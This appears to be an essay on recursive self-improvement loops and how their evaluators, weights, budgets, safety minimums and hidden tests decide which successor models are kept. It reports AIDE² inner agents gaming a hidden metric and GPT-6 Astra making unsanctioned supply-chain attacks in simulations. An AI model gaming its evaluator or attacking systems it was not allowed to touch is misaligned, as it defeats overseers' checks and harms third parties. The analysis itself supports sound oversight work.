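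An agent with a higher score can still produce worse successors. Suppose one agent scores 40 and its three descendants score 42, 43 and 44, while another scores 30 and its descendants score 35, 45 and 55. The first agent is the better programmer, but the second agent's descendants average 45, compared with 43 for the first's. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, tries to account for this. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides its search by "clade-level metaproductivity", where a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants. But someone still has to choose the tests used to score the descendants.

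Other researchers have given the agent control over more of the loop. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the procedure for making changes can also be changed. People therefore make fewer of the decisions than they did for the Darwin Gödel Machine, but these systems still need an evaluator to test whether a new procedure works better than the old one.

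### AIDE²

In July 2026 the company Weco AI introduced AIDE², which has one loop inside another. The inner agent does machine-learning research by writing programs, running them and building on the ones that score well. The outer loop rewrites the inner agent and keeps versions that do better research. AI Agent Store's *Weekly signal* (2026) reports that about 100 steps of the outer loop took eight days and produced several agents that beat a version Weco had tuned by hand for two years. The comparison used held-out benchmarks, which had played no part in selecting the agents.

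The outer loop scored the agents on a metric hidden from them, and The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) reports that the rate of gaming fell from 63% to 34% over seven versions of the inner agent.

Weco also fixed how much the loop could spend on each evaluation, according to the description of a talk by its chief executive, Jiang, in *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research*. A fixed budget makes comparisons fair in one respect, but its size can determine the winner. Suppose one agent scores 70 with either $100 or $1,000 to spend, while another scores 60 with $100 and 90 with $1,000. The loop would keep the first agent if the budget were $100 and the second if it were $1,000. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that raising limits on computing changes both measured ability and how fast the best models appear to improve.

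AIDE² evaluates its inner agent on machine-learning research, which is closer to self-improvement than a programming test is, because such research is how people improve AI. But better results don't by themselves show that the inner agent has become better at rewriting research agents. A direct test would have the newest version run the outer loop and compare the agents it produces with those the original produces.

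### How companies and outsiders measure self-improvement

OpenAI combines several kinds of research work into an index of recursive self-improvement. The Decoder reports that the tasks include debugging research systems, making training more efficient, running experiments and improving another model, and that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5. If these four kinds of task counted equally, Sol could have gained 16.2 points on each, or 64.8 points on one and nothing on the rest. Readers can't tell which from the total alone, and the difference matters to a laboratory that already has efficient training code.

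The index ranks models, but OpenAI uses a separate threshold, called High, to determine when self-improvement becomes dangerous. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches it. The Decoder also reports that Sol carried out the later stages of training for Luna, a smaller model, from a fairly underspecified prompt. When a prompt specifies less, the system has to work out more for itself about what would make the new model better.

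METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research and development across the company. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviews, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

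The estimate rests on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other companies lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

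"Twice as fast" makes sense only on a scale with equal intervals, so Lewis's doubts about the Epoch index apply here too. They matter in practice because Anthropic's safety policy uses the same kind of ratio. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that the company counts progress as dramatically accelerated if it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks it already has. If a different scale gave a ratio of 1.5 instead of 1.9, the same models might look comfortably below the threshold.

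Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the material METR had found most informative, to keep useful information from competitors. METR's tentative view that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration depends partly on the redacted material.

### Three sizes for one speed-up

Cotra also estimated how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the rate of progress. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. Suppose each had contributed one unit a year. If the total has doubled to four units and compute still contributes one, algorithms must now contribute three times as much as before.

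Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. In the simple model Cotra uses, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each, so tripling the rate without more compute for experiments takes nine times the labour. To allow for uncertainty, she gives a range of four to nine times, then raises her estimate to about ten because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff have informally put their own speed-up at about twelve.

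So the same AI could multiply researchers' labour by nine, the rate of algorithmic progress by three and the overall rate of progress by two. Anyone who says that a system has become "nine times better at improving AI" has picked one of these measures, and people with different purposes need not pick the same one.

Simpler counts have the same problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. METR's Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming each line of code was as good as before. In a survey about AI tools, METR (2026) separated speed, which a clock can measure, from value, which it defined as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". Respondents therefore had to judge value by their own standards.

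People still apply such standards throughout AI research. AISI's *Technical primer* (November 2026) describes AI agents that write code, run experiments and in some projects test their own ideas, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. AISI reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a process that needs no human intervention. Such a process would keep selecting successors by whatever standard people last built into its evaluator.

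### A small tilt, repeated

Suppose a loop starts from A and B's parent, which scored 60 on both tests. Each round, it chooses between two candidates, one that scores a point higher in mathematics and one that scores a point higher in advice. If mathematics has a weight of 0.51 and advice 0.49, the first candidate always raises the total more, so the loop keeps it every round and produces A after 30 rounds. If the weights were swapped, the loop would produce B.

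Using these weights only once, to grade A, would give a total of 75.3 or 74.7, a difference hardly anyone would care about. The loop makes the same choice 30 times, which turns that difference into 30 points on each test.

The loop can also make a system worse at one skill while raising its total score. Suppose each round now offers a change that adds two points in mathematics and takes one away in advice. If mathematics has a weight of 0.51 and advice 0.49, the weighted gain is 1.02 and the loss is 0.49, so the loop accepts the change. After 15 rounds, the system scores 90 in mathematics and 45 in advice, while its parent scored 60 in both. Its weighted total has risen from 60 to about 68.

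A small tilt in the weights does much less harm if improvements to one ability get steadily harder. In the earlier example of engineers with 100 hours to spend, *h* hours of training added 3√*h* points. A weight of 0.51 for mathematics would lead them to spend about 52 hours on it and 48 on advice, for scores of about 81.6 and 80.8. With diminishing returns, the neglected ability becomes the easier one to improve, so the loop goes back to it. Self-improvement could weaken this effect, though, if getting better at mathematics also makes the next gain in mathematics easier.

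Diminishing returns on other abilities won't lead a loop to improve an ability with a weight of zero, and a weight can end up close to zero without anyone choosing that. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so if results on advice vary twice as much as results in mathematics, a loop needs four times as many trials to detect a gain of the same size. If each trial also costs ten times as much, because somebody has to wait and see how the advice turned out, a loop with a fixed budget could test forty changes to mathematics for the cost of testing one change to advice.

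People who care most about mathematics could agree that this makes the loop worse at serving a goal that covers both mathematics and advice. They might still refuse to spend forty times as much to correct it, while someone who cares more about advice might think the correction is worth it.

### Do the skills transfer?

None of this would matter much if training a system to prove theorems also taught it to understand people. Suppose each point gained in mathematics adds half a point in advice. Thirty rounds of selecting for mathematics then produce scores of 90 in mathematics and 75 in advice. The advice score is still lower, but everyone is better off than with the parent system. If each point in mathematics added a full point in advice, the tilt toward mathematics would have no effect on either score.

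The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some evidence that improvements transfer. The agent selected for its SWE-bench score gained 14.7 points on Polyglot, nearly as much as the 16.5 gained by the agent selected for Polyglot. The Polyglot agent gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the SWE-bench agent. The agents ran on different language models in the two experiments, which may explain part of this asymmetry. The improved code also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the starting agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the best agent scored 59.5%.

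These results are evidence of general programming skill, since a more precise editing tool helps with almost any code. Zhang and colleagues take them as evidence of general skill, but the same tool would do nothing for someone who wanted advice about a debt. It probably wouldn't make the advice worse either, because the loop didn't change the language model. A loop that retrains the model has more opportunity both to improve other abilities and to damage them.

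Work from 2026 provides evidence of wider transfer. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports gains across domains for the systems with editable improvement procedures, and AIDE² improved on benchmarks not used in its selection. In both cases, however, a program could calculate the test scores.

On the other side, Anthropic reported in *When AI Builds Itself* that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in its judgement about which goals to choose. It may take years to learn whether a research goal was a good choice, so these gaps could reflect a tilt towards easily checked abilities. They could also arise simply because judgement is harder to learn. Lorica makes the related point that METR's findings mostly concern tasks with clear answers and may not apply to more complicated work.

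A model that is better at research may also not be more useful in other ways. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives results from a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model scored 62.8%. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have withheld the unreleased model because it was specialised for internal work, or because it was too capable or dangerous to release.

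Which problems are easy to check can change. Anthropic had automated researchers work on a safety research problem, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the stronger model's potential advantage that a method recovered. Two people spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine AI agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. Anthropic concluded that automated research is already practical for problems whose outcomes somebody can grade.

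A loop can therefore work on safety or advice once someone has found a good way to score them. On present evidence, skills transfer well between similar tasks, but nobody has shown that selecting for programming or mathematics also improves the abilities that are hardest to grade. Researchers could test this by running a loop on programming alone and asking people to judge each generation's advice, without using those judgements in the selection.

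### A more capable but less safe successor

AISI reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. Such attacks reach a target through software it relies on. Astra is also far better than the earlier models at the ARC-AGI-3 games, but it doesn't beat them on every test if avoiding unsanctioned attacks is one of the tests.

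One answer is that safety is separate from intelligence, so a less safe successor may be a better general intelligence but a worse thing to build. This is a reasonable use of the word "intelligence", and it keeps one dispute out of the definition. But a loop keeps or rejects whole systems, so builders who leave safety out of the evaluator for this reason have still decided to give it no weight when the loop chooses a successor.

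Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He used "improve" to refer only to capabilities, and argued that there could be too much of this improvement. In November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies' strongest models could be safely released. These employees can accept that the models are more capable than earlier ones and still deny that this makes them better successors.

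Much of their disagreement with more confident colleagues is about facts, such as how likely a model is to cause harm and whether training can fix it, and better evidence could narrow that part. But two people who agreed that a model had a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster might still disagree about whether faster medical research was worth the risk, and more testing of the model couldn't settle that.

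A laboratory that decides not to release a model can still use it internally to write code for, train and test the next one. AISI points out that the more of this work AI systems do, the more each generation shapes the next. Zhang and colleagues warned in 2025 that a self-improving loop could amplify misaligned behaviour over successive generations if the benchmarks leave out safety. A laboratory therefore needs a standard for the models it uses to develop others, as well as for those it releases.

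### Minimum requirements and hidden tests

If builders combine capability and safety into one weighted score, a large enough gain in capability can offset any loss in safety. With a weight of 0.9 on capability and 0.1 on safety, a successor that gains 10 points in capability and loses 50 in safety has a net gain of 4, so the loop keeps it. Builders can prevent this by setting a minimum safety score. If the minimum is 80, the loop rejects a successor that scores 45, however capable it is.

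The Darwin Gödel Machine already sets a minimum by admitting to its archive only agents that can edit code. People with different values can often agree on a minimum more easily than on a weight, because they only need to agree on what is unacceptable. Someone still has to choose the minimum, and a cautious person and an impatient one may choose very differently.

A loop that only requires a minimum safety score will also tend to let safety fall to that minimum. If the minimum is 80, a system starts at 95, and each round trades one point of safety for two of capability, the score reaches 80 after 15 rounds, and every successor passes. Requiring each candidate to be at least as safe as the safest earlier version would prevent this, but it would also rule out a tiny loss of safety in return for an enormous gain in capability.

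Luck can also weaken a requirement. Suppose the safety test has a typical error of 3 points, normally distributed, and a loop submits 20 candidates whose true score is 76. Each has about a 9% chance of reaching 80, so the chance that at least one passes is about 85%. A candidate that passed would have about a 9% chance of passing again on fresh questions. Catching these lucky passes is the main reason for hidden tests, along with making the evaluator harder to exploit. If a loop uses a hidden test to choose between hundreds of candidates, it will gradually select for luck on that test too, so its builders need another test that isn't used for selection.

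Hidden tests correct mistakes about how good a system is at whatever they measure, but they can't account for abilities that nobody thought to measure. For example, a mathematics test still measures only mathematics when it is kept secret.

### Several evaluators and archives

Builders could require several evaluators to approve each change. If five evaluators each wrongly approve 10% of bad changes, and their mistakes are independent, only one bad change in 100,000 will pass. But if each also wrongly rejects 10% of good changes, only 59% of good changes will pass. The protection is much weaker if the evaluators are language models with similar training, because they may all make the same mistake.

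Evaluators can also represent people who want different things. If one gives most weight to mathematics and another to advice, requiring both to approve amounts to Sen's intersection method, and the loop cannot rank A against B. The evaluators might include people who had no part in designing the loop. Weco's research agent Aiden was the top contributor to a hiring contest that OpenAI ran. In *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research*, Jiang (2026) asks whether such agents can produce work that other engineers will adopt and build on, not just score well on their own machines. Engineers who adopt the work apply their own standards to it, but they may share a taste for what engineers do well.

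An archive lets a loop keep both A and B while people continue to argue about them. It can also lead to better agents. In the SWE-bench experiment, the best agent had ancestors from rounds 4 and 56 that scored lower than their parents, and a loop that always rejected lower scores would have discarded them. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always built on the latest working agent, the loop did worse because one bad change made later improvements harder.

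But the Darwin Gödel Machine picks parents from its archive roughly in proportion to their scores, so an agent that scores 50% is picked about two and a half times as often as one that scores 20% and has the same number of descendants. If the score covers only mathematics, B will stay in the archive but have few descendants.

### Who sets the standard

At present AI companies mostly write the standards for themselves. Chan and Huamani note that the Trump administration has encouraged companies to police themselves on safety, and that most public information about the risks comes from the companies. METR is a useful outside check because it takes no payment for its assessments and has disagreed with the company it was assessing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models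 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. However, Anthropic had written that threshold, and the agreement METR worked under let Anthropic redact what METR published.

A public authority could set minimum requirements for every company and demand evidence that a company would rather keep secret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report. An authority would also have to choose what to measure, and its choices could be as partisan as a company's. But citizens who objected could try to change those choices by voting, giving evidence or going to court, whereas people outside a company usually have no say in what its evaluator rewards.

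Law is better suited to setting a minimum than a complete ranking. A law could forbid companies to use any system below a certain safety score as a parent for new systems, without deciding which of two systems is the better general intelligence. A law that fixed the weight of mathematics for every loop would impose the same weight on a proof-checking firm and a debt-advice service, and neither would have any reason to want it.

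A public standard also has to keep up with the loops. AISI warns that faster research could outpace people's ability to measure what systems can do and to test safeguards. AIDE² went through seven versions in eight days. At that rate, if an authority took a month to test one version, the loop would have produced about 26 more by the time it finished. The authority could require the loop to wait for the result, but that would slow safety research along with everything else.
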